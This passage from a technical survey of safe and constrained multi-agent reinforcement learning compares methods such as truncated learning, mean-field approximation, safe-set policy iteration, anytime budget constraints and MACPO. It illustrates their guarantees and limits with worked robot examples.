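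The resulting error in the policy gradient is at most a constant times $\phi_0^{\kappa}$, where $\phi_0$ is below 1. If $\phi_0 = 1/2$, each extra link halves the bound. But this depends on how strongly the agents affect one another. Let $M_{ij}$ be the largest total change in agent $i$'s next-state probabilities that agent $j$ can cause by changing its own state and action. It lies between 0 and 2. The assumption is that for some $\omega > 0$,

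$$\max_i \sum_j e^{\omega d(i,j)} M_{ij} \ <\ \frac{2}{\gamma},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between the two agents and $\phi_0 = e^{-\omega}$.

The sum includes agent $i$'s effect on itself, which takes up most of the limit in robotics. A robot that stays put ends up in a different place depending on where it started, so $M_{ii} = 2$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 2.22, which leaves 0.22 for all the other agents. For the error bound to halve with each link, two adjacent neighbours could each change the robot's next position with a probability of at most 2.8 per cent, or 0.25 per cent with a discount factor of 0.99. Robots that can block a doorway far exceed these probabilities, and the share left for other agents shrinks to zero as the discounted total approaches a long-run average.

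*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* gives a weaker condition that does apply to average rewards. It builds a matrix $H$ from the agents' influence on one another and from how strongly their policies react to changes in state. Earlier conditions require every row of $H$ to add up to less than 1. The new one requires only that the spectral radius of $H$, roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step, be below 1. Suppose agent 2 affects agent 1 with strength 1, agent 1 affects agent 2 with strength 0.1, and neither affects its own next state. The first row adds up to 1, so the old condition fails, but the spectral radius is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, so the new one holds. More random policies react less to changes in state, so they meet the condition more easily, but they may earn less reward. The result does not cover constraints.

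### What truncated learning guarantees

In the method of Ying and colleagues, each agent has its own constraint on the expected discounted time it spends in different states and actions. The constraint can be nonlinear, such as a minimum entropy that makes the agent spread its time over many states.

Their multipliers work differently from those of the patrol robots. If $G_i$ is agent $i$'s current surplus, with negative values for a shortfall, the update is

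$$\lambda_i = \min\Big\{\lambda_{\max},\ \max\Big\{0,\ -\frac{\eta\,G_i}{N}\Big\}\Big\}.$$

The multiplier depends only on the current shortfall, so an agent that needs a multiplier of $\lambda$ to keep its policy steady must have a lasting shortfall of $\lambda N/\eta$. Ying and colleagues make $\eta$ grow with the cube root of the number of iterations $T$, so a thousand times as many iterations reduce this shortfall to a tenth.

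The algorithm is guaranteed to come close to a first-order stationary point, where small changes to the policy parameters cannot noticeably raise the Lagrangian and small changes to the multipliers cannot noticeably lower it. The combined squared error at the best iteration is of order $T^{-2/3} + \phi_0^{2\kappa}$. If this error is $E$ and an agent's multiplier is at least 1 below its cap, the definition implies that the agent's shortfall is at most $N\sqrt{E}$. With 20 agents and $E = 0.0001$, this bound is 0.2. An agent whose multiplier has reached the cap may have a much larger shortfall. The stationary point may also be a poor one, as when two robots stay at one dock because neither gains by being the only one to leave.

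The largest test used 20 agents in Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball from right to left. Each piston could see the ball only when the ball was nearby. With $\kappa = 3$ the team needed fewer training iterations than with $\kappa = 1$, but final performance was similar. A radius of one link ($\kappa = 1$) can therefore be enough even when the ball has to pass every piston.

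In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) combine truncation with trust regions, which limit how far a policy can move in one update, and have agents update one after another. They prove that these updates can improve the joint policy and meet the constraints, under two assumptions about how influence decays with distance. Their practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, replaces the exact constrained updates with multipliers.

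They tested it on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues' conference slides (2024), performance improved considerably once $\kappa$ reached 3, and in some tasks, including a four-agent ant, the method matched or beat a version with a central critic. No two agents in a connected team of four are more than three links apart, so $\kappa = 3$ includes every agent in that task. The largest team in their experiments had 12 agents.

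### Letting neighbours' policies interact

Agents can also learn while sharing multipliers only locally, as in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds truncation and lets each agent's policy depend on the states and policy parameters of agents up to $\kappa_p$ links away.

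Each agent keeps estimates of everyone's policy parameters and multipliers and exchanges them with its neighbours over a changing network. Dai and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values. This avoids broadcasting private parameters to everyone, but the number of stored copies across a team of $N$ agents still grows with $N^2$.

Their error bound does not require weak interactions. It relies on the time an effect needs to travel. If policies depend on agents up to $\kappa_p$ links away, a disturbance can cross $\kappa_p$ links per step. One that starts just outside a radius of $\kappa$ therefore needs $\lceil(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p\rceil$ steps to arrive, where the brackets mean rounding up. Discounting has reduced its weight by then, so the gradient error is at most a constant times

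$$\gamma^{\lceil(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p\rceil}.$$

This factor shrinks slowly as the radius grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa_p = 1$, reducing it to a tenth requires a radius of 21 links. The constant is also large. In the paper's experiment, which used $\kappa = \kappa_p = 1$, the bound is about 4.5 times the largest value the gradient could take.

The agents in that experiment were 25 wireless transmitters in a five-by-five grid, sharing 16 access points. A transmission could succeed only if no other agent used the same access point at the same time. Each agent's expected discounted number of transmissions had to stay below 3.56, out of a possible 10. Over 16 random seeds, the new algorithm earned more reward than the method of Ying and colleagues and a version of MAPPO with multipliers. All three started above the limit, and the new algorithm was the first to get below it.

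The experiment provides little evidence about truncation, because each agent used rewards from up to three links away, which in this grid covers between 16 and all 25 of the agents. It also provides little evidence about the value of reacting to neighbours, because the policy that Dai and colleagues tested depends only on the agent's own state. The policy gives a weight of 0.9 to the agent's own parameters and 0.1 to the average of its neighbours' parameters. An independent agent could store the same weighted sum and behave identically, so the higher reward must come from differences in training, not from a richer set of policies.

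The convergence theorem covers only the policy part of the stationarity condition. Dai and colleagues point out that meeting this part does not make the policy feasible, and leave a bound on constraint violation to future work.

The argument behind almost-sure feasibility still holds when the dynamics are coupled. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues sum the multiplier updates, which bounds the shortfall in every run, whatever the dynamics, as long as the multipliers keep accumulating during deployment. The difficult part is finding a team policy good enough to keep the multipliers bounded. Truncated learning might find such a policy if the policies also took the multipliers as inputs, but neither Ying and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues train policies that do.

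### Replacing individuals with a population average

If all the agents are alike and none matters much individually, it may be enough to know how many are in each state. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (2022) models a team by the share of agents in each state and the share taking each action. If each agent has 20 possible states, the model has 20 state shares whether the team has ten agents or a million.

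The error comes from treating random shares as if they were fixed. If $N$ agents are independently distributed over $|\mathcal{X}|$ states, the actual shares differ from the expected ones by at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal{X}|/N}$ on average, adding up the differences over all states. The same applies to the $|\mathcal{U}|$ actions. Rewards, costs and transitions must all change smoothly with the shares, so the overall error is of order

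$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal{X}|} + \sqrt{|\mathcal{U}|}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 20 states, the bound on the difference in state shares is 1.41 for ten agents, 0.45 for 100, and 0.14 for 1,000. The difference can never exceed 2, so the bound for ten agents is almost useless. This approximation suits large teams in which every agent slightly affects every other, while truncation works best in sparse networks.

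The constraint limits one expected cost for the whole population. Because the model's estimate of that cost is slightly wrong, a policy that barely meets the limit in the model may exceed it in the real team. A designer therefore has to aim for a stricter limit, and the theorem assumes that some policy can meet one.

The smoothness assumption rules out the patrol task. When the only robot in a region leaves, the shares change by $2/N$ in total, but the reward for that region falls from 1 to 0. The reward can therefore change by at least $N/2$ per unit change in the shares, so the error bound grows with $\sqrt{N}$ instead of shrinking. Requiring a region to contain at least 10 per cent of the agents on average would not cause this problem.

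### Splitting reward and constraints within each policy

DeCOM, which Yang and colleagues tested with 500 agents, simplifies the optimisation without changing the description of the environment. It gives every agent a base policy and a perturbation policy. Training improves the base policies for reward and then adjusts the perturbation policies to reduce constraint violations, instead of solving one large constrained problem at each update. When an agent updates its base policy, it also uses gradients from its neighbours, so it can account for how its actions affect them.

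Yang and colleagues prove that, despite this split, some DeCOM policy achieves the same expected average reward and costs as the best policy for the original problem. The theorem does not establish whether training will find that policy. Reducing violations can lower the reward, and raising the reward again can bring the violations back. Small adjustments may also fail at the two loading docks, where both robots have to move together.

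### Combining values learned for pairs

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use a coordination graph that links every pair of agents. Each agent still moves independently of the others. For each pair, one function, $Q_0$, estimates future reward, and another, $Q_1$, estimates the future constraint value, which is negative when the agents collide. All pairs share the same two functions, so the number of networks does not grow with the team. The agents look for the joint action that maximises the sum of $Q_0 + \lambda Q_1$ over all pairs.

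The multiplier $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between reward and constraint without retraining. In an example from the paper, action A has values of 10 for reward and −5 for the constraint, while action B has 9 and −1. A is better if $\lambda$ is below 0.25, and B is better above that.

For ten agents with five actions, an exhaustive search would compare almost ten million joint actions at every step. The agents instead use an algorithm called Max-Sum:

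1. For each pair, calculate the best total that each agent's possible actions could achieve, given the latest messages from the other agent.
2. Each agent adds up the results from its other pairs and passes the total on to this pair.
3. After several rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total.

With 45 pairs and 25 joint actions per pair, each round involves only 1,125 combinations. The method is exact on a graph without loops, but with three or more agents, linking every pair creates loops and the result is approximate.

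The bound on the error in the team's value estimates has three parts:

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{MS}}}{1-\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The first arises because each pair learns as if it could choose its members' actions without regard to their other pairs. The second comes from Max-Sum, and the third from having only $n$ samples. Neural networks add a fourth. If each agent belongs to only one pair, $\beta$ is zero.

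This bound does not establish feasibility. $Q_1$ estimates future collisions as if the agents will later maximise reward alone, but they actually use $Q_0 + \lambda Q_1$ at every step. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that this makes the team more cautious, but it can also cause collisions. Suppose one action leads to a single certain collision, while another would lead to three if the agents later maximised reward alone, but they would in fact avoid all three. The actions have $Q_1$ values of −1 and −3, so if their rewards are equal, the agents choose the certain collision. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees do not strictly apply to the policy the agents follow.

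The analysis also assumes strong duality even though the agents choose independently. The two loading docks satisfy its stated conditions but can have a duality gap of 3/4. The analysis further assumes that some policy meets the constraint with slack, which was impossible in the experiments because the threshold was zero collisions. As a result, every collision raised the multipliers during training and nothing lowered them.

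Tests of a single trained model at a range of fixed values of $\lambda$ traced the trade-off between coverage and safety. Teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents had to cover the same number of landmarks as agents without colliding. With three agents and moderate values of $\lambda$, the team covered 70 to 82 per cent of the landmarks at safety levels of 93 to 99 per cent. When $\lambda$ was almost zero, agents crowded around the same landmarks, which reduced coverage and caused collisions. When $\lambda$ was 5 or more, agents moved erratically to avoid each other and sometimes caused new collisions.

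A single trained model gave better combinations of coverage and safety than the alternatives, which had to be trained separately for each trade-off. With ten agents, MAPPO sometimes matched the model's coverage, but less consistently. The larger teams also had smaller agents (in the team of ten, the radius was 0.051 instead of 0.08), which made collisions easier to avoid.

### Training on small teams or with less data

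To reduce the computation needed for training, *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) trains policies on small teams and transfers them to larger ones without further training. It uses graph neural networks, which apply the same calculation to each agent and its neighbours whatever the size of the team. The larger team may violate a constraint that the small team met, especially if crowding creates situations that never occurred in training.

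*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains teams of two and four agents to move a simulated body within a speed limit. It uses one million interactions with the environment, compared with ten million for the two established methods it is tested against. Using fewer interactions helps when data are hard to collect, but it does not address how the joint problem grows as agents are added.

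*TRIDENT* (2026) tested teams of up to 32 drones. In a separate test, the full method had a total violation score of 1.4. Its safety mechanism uses a Lyapunov function, which is designed to limit drift towards unsafe states. Replacing this mechanism with an ordinary Lagrangian raised the violation score to 8.3 but hardly changed the reward.

### Comparing the methods

Published comparisons can make these guarantees look stronger than they are. In their paper on separable dynamics, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues label three methods as enforcing safety at every step: that of Ying and colleagues, that of Zhang, Li and colleagues, and that of *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021). But Ying and colleagues constrain an expected discounted quantity, and the other two methods use expected cumulative costs. Li and Azizan observe that most safe multi-agent methods limit only cumulative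 costs of this kind.

The table also shows why the size of the largest tested team is not enough to compare the methods. DeCOM has run with 20 times as many agents as the method of Dai and colleagues, but neither result guarantees that the trained team is feasible. The thousand-building result is not comparable with these two because the buildings did not affect one another's states.

| Method | Simplification | Error or loss | Constraint and guarantee | Team size |
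|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Ignores agents more than $\kappa$ links away | Gradient error of order $\phi_0^{\kappa}$ | Expected discounted quantity for each agent; near-stationary point | 20 tested |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Truncation with small, sequential updates | Depends on how fast influence decays | Expected cost; improvement and feasibility in theory, under decay assumptions | 12 tested |
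| Dai and colleagues | Truncation with policies that depend on neighbours | Gradient error of order $\gamma^{\lceil(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p\rceil}$ | Expected discounted quantity for each agent; stationary policy, feasibility not covered | 25 tested |
| *Mean-Field Approximation* | Replaces individuals with population shares | Of order $(\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal{X}\rvert}+\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal{U}\rvert})/\sqrt{N}$ | Expected cost for the population; approximates the finite team's problem | More accurate as $N$ grows |
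| Yang and colleagues | Alternates between reward and constraints | None from splitting the policy; training may fall short | Expected average costs; an equally good split policy exists | 500 tested |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | Adds up values learned for pairs; assumes independent movement | Errors from overlapping pairs, Max-Sum, sampling and neural networks | Expected discounted quantity; guarantee does not strictly cover the policy in use | 10 tested |

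## Constraints that must hold at every step

Patrol robots can make up for neglecting a region later, but they cannot undo a collision. Collision avoidance therefore needs a per-step constraint, which requires $h(S_t) \ge 0$ at every time $t$. A state that satisfies this constraint may still make a later violation unavoidable.

Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor and must stay at least one metre apart, so $h$ is the gap in metres minus 1. At each step a robot can raise its speed by one metre per step, lower it by one or hold it, and it then moves at the new speed for that step. A robot at speed 4 that brakes at every step still covers $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ metres before it stops. If both robots are at speed 4 and 12 metres apart, the state is acceptable, but even if both start braking immediately, the gap shrinks to 6, 2 and then 0 metres.

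### Turning a distant violation into a limit on the next action

A controlled-invariant set is a set of acceptable states that the agents can always choose to remain in. From every state in the set, some joint action leads only to states that are also in the set. In the corridor, the largest such set contains the states where the gap is at least

$$1 + \frac{v_1(v_1-1)}{2} + \frac{v_2(v_2-1)}{2},$$

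where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the robots' speeds and each fraction is a braking distance. At speed 4 the robots need a gap of 13 metres.

A team that knows this set can stay safe by looking only one step ahead and choosing a joint action that keeps the next state in the set. Suppose both robots are at speed 3 with a gap of 15 metres. If both hold their speed, the gap falls to 9 metres and they need 7, so this is safe. If one accelerates while the other holds, the gap falls to 8 metres but they need 10, so they can no longer avoid a violation. If one accelerates while the other brakes, the gap falls to 9 metres and they need 8, so this is also safe.

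### Finding the safe set one agent at a time

Li and Azizan find such a set with a safety policy, whose only aim is to avoid violations. Their basic method assumes finitely many states, deterministic movement and agents that all see the whole state. The value of a joint safety policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \inf_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma_h^{t+1}\, h(S_t), \qquad S_0 = s,$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. The value is negative if the policy ever violates the constraint. Otherwise it is exactly zero, because the discounted terms shrink towards zero. The states with value zero therefore form a controlled-invariant set. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, two braking robots at speed 4 have a value of 0 if they start 13 metres apart and $-0.9^4 = -0.66$ if they start 12 metres apart.

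The value also satisfies a one-step equation,

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \gamma_h \min\big\{h(s),\ V_h^{\pi}(s')\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state under $\pi$. The algorithm solves this equation for the current policy and then improves the policy one agent at a time, in random order. Each agent picks the action that leads to the best safety value, given its teammates' latest choices, and keeps its current action if there is a tie. For five robots with six actions each, this means comparing 30 actions per state instead of 7,776 joint actions. The number of joint states still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

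These updates never lower the safety value of any state, so the safe set never shrinks. They end in a Nash equilibrium, but the safe set may be smaller than the largest possible one. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a pillar. They pass it safely if both steer left, but drop the beam if only one does. If their initial policy drives them straight into the pillar, neither robot can prevent the accident alone, so the algorithm classes the state as unsafe. The final safe set can therefore depend on the initial policy and the order of the updates.

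Li and Azizan extend the method to random movement by replacing the value of the next state with the lowest value among all next states with positive probability. The guarantee then holds almost surely, but a very unlikely next state counts as much as a certain one. For example, if the robots' brakes can fail with probability 0.001 at each step, the safe set excludes every state in which one robot is moving towards the other, because the brakes could fail for enough steps in a row to violate the constraint.

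### Earning reward inside the safe set

In the full algorithm, multi-agent dual policy iteration, each agent has a task policy as well as a safety policy. The task policies start as copies of the safety policies. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Improve the safety policies as above and update the safe set.
2. Copy the safety policies into the task policies at states outside the previous safe set, and calculate the reward that the task policies earn.
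3. At each state in the new safe set, let the agents take turns to choose the action with the highest expected reward. Each agent may choose only actions that keep the next state in the set, given its teammates' latest choices.
4. At all other states, use the safety policies.

An agent always has at least one permitted action in step 3. Either its task policy has just copied a safe action, or its previous choice was safe and remains so because the set never shrinks.

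Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent can increase the team's reward by changing its own policy without breaking the shared constraint. The corridor shows how this can fall short of the best joint policy. Suppose robot 1 earns 3 per metre, robot 2 earns 1 per metre, and only the next step counts. With both robots at speed 3 and a gap of 15 metres, the rewards are:

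| | Robot 2 brakes | Robot 2 holds | Robot 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 brakes | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Robot 1 holds | 11 | 12 | Unsafe |
| Robot 1 accelerates | 14 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The outcomes with rewards of 10, 12 and 14 are all generalised Nash equilibria. If both robots start by braking and robot 1 updates first, it accelerates, robot 2 keeps braking and the team earns 14. If robot 2 updates first, it accelerates, robot 1 must brake to stay safe and the team stays at 10.

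The table also shows that the robots cannot choose from separate lists of safe actions. If each independently accelerated half the time and braked otherwise, both would accelerate a quarter of the time and leave the safe set. The algorithm avoids this by using deterministic policies.

### Tests on simulated robots

For problems too large for tables, Li and Azizan developed Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic (MADAC), which uses neural networks. They tested it on three simulated robots whose joints are controlled by separate agents. They split each robot's joints among agents in two ways, which gave six settings with two to four agents.

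The robots earned reward mainly for moving forward quickly. One robot, HalfCheetah, had to keep its speed at or below 2.5 and its torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3. Walker2D had to keep its speed at or below 1.5 and its torso height between 1.0 and 1.8. Ant had to keep its torso height between 0.2 and 1.0 and avoid flipping over or touching zigzag walls.

Over five training runs per setting, MADAC earned much more reward than the existing safe methods MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with similar or fewer violations overall. On Ant, its rewards were close to those of HASAC, an unconstrained method that violated the limits heavily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but less safe on the other two robots. During training on HalfCheetah, MADAC first learned to run fast, violating the limits heavily, and only later learned to stay within them.

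Li and Azizan note that MADAC lacks the strict guarantees of the exact algorithm. It replaces the list of safe actions with a multiplier for each agent, which it adjusts using the average safety value over a sample of states. If the network overestimates safety in some states, the average can hide violations in others.

### Budgets that must never run out

If the state includes the remaining budget, a limit on total damage or energy use becomes a requirement that the budget stay at or above zero at every step.

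Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget that an agent needs to take action $a$ safely in state $s$, when each step causes either one unit of damage or none:

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{\text{damage is possible on the way to } s'\} + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum covers every next state with positive probability, and the minimum assumes the agent then acts as safely as it can. An action is safe if the remaining budget is at least $k_*(s,a)$. In the left-or-right example, $k_*$ is 1 for left, which earns a reward but causes damage, and 0 for right, which ends the episode.

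With a budget of 5, the agent can earn 5 in every episode. If the limit applied only to expected damage, the best memoryless policy would go left with probability 5/6 at each step. It would also earn 5 on average, but its damage would exceed 5 in about a third of episodes ($(5/6)^6$).

To calculate $k_*$, the agent needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose there are 100 states and five actions, and every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. With a simulator that can start from any state, about 1,600 samples of each state-action pair are enough to find every possible transition with 99 per cent confidence. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.0001, the agent needs a hundred times as many samples. *Assured RL*, an earlier paper by Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), also identified unsafe actions separately from the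 reward.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allow costs of any size. If $g_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $b$ is the budget, their anytime constraint over $H$ steps is

$$P\left(\sum_{t=0}^{k} g_t \le b \ \text{ for every } k < H\right) = 1.$$

Costs can be negative, for example when a vehicle refuels. Limiting only the final total would then be too weak, since a vehicle could run out of fuel before reaching the petrol station.

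### Five jobs and two batteries

Suppose robots A and B each have 15 units of charge and must together complete five jobs, in order, that need 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 units. Each job requires one robot. The jobs need 30 units in total, so the robots must use all their charge. The table compares planning ahead with a rule that gives each job to the robot with more charge left, or to A if they are tied.

| Job | Energy | Robot with more charge | Charge left (A, B) | Planned robot | Charge left (A, B) |
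|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | A | 7, 15 | A | 7, 15 |
| 2 | 7 | B | 7, 8 | A | 0, 15 |
| 3 | 6 | B | 7, 2 | B | 0, 9 |
| 4 | 5 | A | 2, 2 | B | 0, 4 |
| 5 | 4 | Neither can do it | – | B | 0, 0 |

The simple rule fails at job 2, but the failure only becomes visible at job 5. After job 2, the robots have 7 and 8 units left, and no combination of the remaining jobs needs exactly 7. The state looks safe, as it did for the robots in the corridor, but a violation is already unavoidable.

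A computer can avoid this mistake by working backwards from the last job. Before each job, it keeps only the battery levels from which the team can still finish. These levels are the controlled-invariant set again, with remaining charge as part of the state.

### Why finding any feasible policy can be hard

The number of possible battery levels can grow very quickly with the number of jobs. Thirty jobs can be divided between two robots in $2^{30}$ ways, or about a billion. If the jobs' energy needs are small whole numbers, many of these divisions leave the same battery levels, so the computer has few states to check, but nearly every division can lead to a different state if the needs have many digits.

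Deciding whether such a division exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding any feasible policy is NP-hard with two budgets, even for a single agent. Even with one budget, finding the best policy is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.

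*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends the analysis to games in which each player has its own reward and budget. Even with one state, two players and two joint actions, deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard. McMahan's algorithm builds a tree of possible states and accumulated costs. A state is feasible if at least one joint action leads to another feasible state under every possible outcome.

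Whether one agent's action is feasible may again depend on what the others do. In the battery example, exactly one robot must take each job, so whether robot A should take a job depends on whether robot B does. McMahan handles this with a linear program that gives positive probability only to feasible joint actions. The resulting equilibria may require the players to correlate their random choices, so the polynomial-time results do not cover players who randomise independently.

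McMahan and Zhu prove that a single agent under an anytime constraint never needs randomness. Every action that a feasible policy might draw must itself be safe, so the agent can always pick the best of them. The same holds for a cooperative team whose members all see the whole state and all the accumulated costs, because such a team can be treated as one agent. A deterministic joint policy is also a product policy, so the agents can carry it out independently, and the duality gap that arises when independent agents must meet average constraints does not occur. The remaining difficulty is finding the best policy.

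### What approximation buys

McMahan and Zhu make the search faster by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small amount $\ell$, so that many different totals become equal. When costs are non-negative, the rounded total over $H$ steps is at most $H\ell$ below the true one. They set $\ell = \epsilon/H$ to limit the overrun to $\epsilon$. The resulting policy achieves at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to $\epsilon$.

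In the battery example, rounding down to multiples of 2 changes the energy needs to 8, 6, 6, 4 and 4. Jobs 2 and 3 now look the same, so the algorithm might assign jobs 1 and 3 to A and the rest to B. B would then need 16 units, one more than it has.

If the budget is strict, the algorithm can plan with a budget of $b - \epsilon$ instead, so that any overrun stays within $b$. The policy is then feasible, but it may earn much less reward than the best policy for the full budget, or the algorithm may find no policy at all. In the battery example, reducing each battery's budget by even half a unit leaves 29 units for jobs that need 30.

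The approximate method can be much faster than the exact one. On random knapsack problems, McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate method, with a permitted overrun of 10 per cent, took two seconds for 100 steps. In their tests on problems with up to 50 steps, its rewards were close to those of the strictly feasible version, even in the worst of ten trials at each length.

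Many separate budgets are still difficult to handle with approximation. With 100 steps, costs of up to 1 per step and a permitted overrun of 1, the method may have to distinguish about 10,000 levels of accumulated cost for a single budget shared by the team. If five robots each have their own budget, there may be $10^{20}$ combinations of levels.

### Recording costs or recording multipliers

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also gives the policy the remaining budget as an input. It makes the task cost infinite once the budget falls below zero, so the best policy never exceeds the budget if that is possible. The method changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so it works with many existing algorithms. Varying the starting budget during training can produce one policy for a range of budgets.

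Implementations replace the infinite cost with a large number $n$, because learning algorithms cannot handle infinite values. A finite cost weakens the guarantee. With $n = 100$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted cost of exceeding the budget is at most $100/(1-0.99) = 10{,}000$. An agent would therefore accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the budget to save more than 10 in expected task cost.

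*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) shows that an infinite penalty enforces a hard budget, while a large enough finite one limits the probability of exceeding it. For example, suppose the best policy earns 100 without a budget, and the best policy that never exceeds a budget of 10 earns 80. A penalty of 200 for every unit of cost in an episode that exceeds the budget then keeps the probability of exceeding it below 1 per cent. To reduce this limit to 0.1 per cent, the penalty has to be 2,000.

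Sootla and colleagues argue that the policy can use the accumulated cost in place of the multiplier that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give it. This is right for a hard budget, because a multiplier reacts only after the agent has exceeded the budget. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 and uses one unit of energy on each step it drives fast, and that it may drive fast on 10 per cent of steps on average. If it updates its multiplier after every step with $\eta = 0.05$, the multiplier rises by 0.045 after each fast step and falls by 0.005 after each slow one. If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot drives fast for 23 steps before it passes 1. The robot uses 30 units in the first 100 steps, three times the permitted average. Over 10,000 steps, it drives fast 10.2 per cent of the time.

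This is acceptable if the limit is on average energy use. But if the robot has a 10-unit battery that must last 100 steps, it runs out of charge after step 10. A policy that tracks the remaining charge can drive fast ten times and then slow down.

However, a fixed total budget cannot replace a limit on the long-run average. A budget of 1,000 units would last 10,000 steps at the permitted rate, after which the robot could never drive fast again. McMahan and Zhu note that policies for their kind of constraint would have a long-run average cost of zero.

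The guarantee depends only partly on what the policy records. Yu and colleagues also record accumulated violations, but their penalty rises by a limited amount for each further unit of violation. The agent can therefore violate the constraint for a while and make up for it later, which suits a constraint on a long-run average.

| Extra input to the policy | Effect of exceeding the limit | What the method enforces |
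|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget, with unsafe actions removed | Cannot happen | A hard budget in every run |
| Remaining budget, with a finite penalty (Sootla and colleagues in practice) | A large but limited cost | A hard budget only approximately |
| Accumulated violation, with a penalty of limited slope (Yu and colleagues) | A growing incentive to recover | A long-run average |
| Multipliers (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues) | Higher weight on the constraint | A long-run average |

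A patrol team may need both a safe set and multipliers. It could remove every joint action that leads out of the safe set and use the multipliers to choose among the rest. The multipliers would then stay bounded only if the robots could exceed their required shares without leaving the safe set. If two busy regions lie at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, keeping a safe distance may slow the robots so much that they cannot meet their shares, and at least one multiplier would grow without bound.

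## Keeping the team safe while it is still learning

MADAC learned to keep its simulated robots within their limits by first breaking them. A team that learns on real machines may not be able to risk such violations. If so, it needs the fourth guarantee, which covers every step of training.

No learner can guarantee safety while it is still learning unless it has some prior knowledge. Suppose a robot can leave a room by two doors, and behind one of them is a staircase it would fall down. The robot knows nothing about either door and tries the left one first with probability $p$. It falls with probability $p$ if the staircase is on the left and $1-p$ if it is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so every learning rule is dangerous in at least one of the two cases. Staying in the room would help only if the robot already knew that staying was safe.

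How much a robot must know to learn safely depends on the constraint. A limit on expected cost allows small risks, so a robot with one safe policy can occasionally try something else. Under a per-step constraint, a robot that knows only one safe policy has to keep repeating it, because any untried action might violate the constraint. Methods that enforce per-step constraints during training therefore need a model of how the agents move.

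| Method | What the designer must know | What holds during training if that knowledge is correct |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO, in theory | A safe starting policy and exact cost values | Every policy meets its limits on expected cost |
| Zero-violation learning | A policy that is safe with room to spare, and its costs | The same, with a chosen probability such as 99 per cent |
| Shields | Every possible transition in a finite model | Every step is safe in every run |
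| Control barrier functions | The equations of motion | Every moment is safe in every run |
| Constraint-manifold control | The equations of motion and the teammates' current movements | Every moment is safe in every run |

### Small updates from a safe policy

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2021, and later papers use them as baselines. Each agent $i$ has a limit $c_i$ on its expected discounted cost $J_i(\pi)$. The paper proves that an idealised version of MACPO satisfies the constraints "at every iteration", meaning that every joint policy in the training sequence has $J_i(\pi) \le c_i$. Individual steps can still be unsafe. For example, if a crash has cost 1 and the limit is 0.5, a policy that crashes immediately in half of its runs is feasible.

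The proof relies on a bound on how much a change of policy can raise the cost:

$$J_i(\bar\pi) \ \le\ J_i(\pi) + L_i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_{n=1}^{N} D(\pi_n, \bar\pi_n), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\bar\pi$ the new one. $L_i$ estimates the change in cost, assuming the agents visit the same states as before. $D$ measures how far an agent's policy has moved, using the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state. $A_i$ is the cost advantage of an action, which is its extra cost compared with the current policy's average. An agent may make only updates that keep the right-hand side below the limit.

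These updates can be tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and cost advantages of up to 1, $\nu_i$ is 39,600. If the team is 1 unit below the limit and $L_i$ is zero, the divergences can total at most 0.000025. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could then shift those probabilities only to about 50.4 and 49.6 per cent, and only if no teammate changes its policy.

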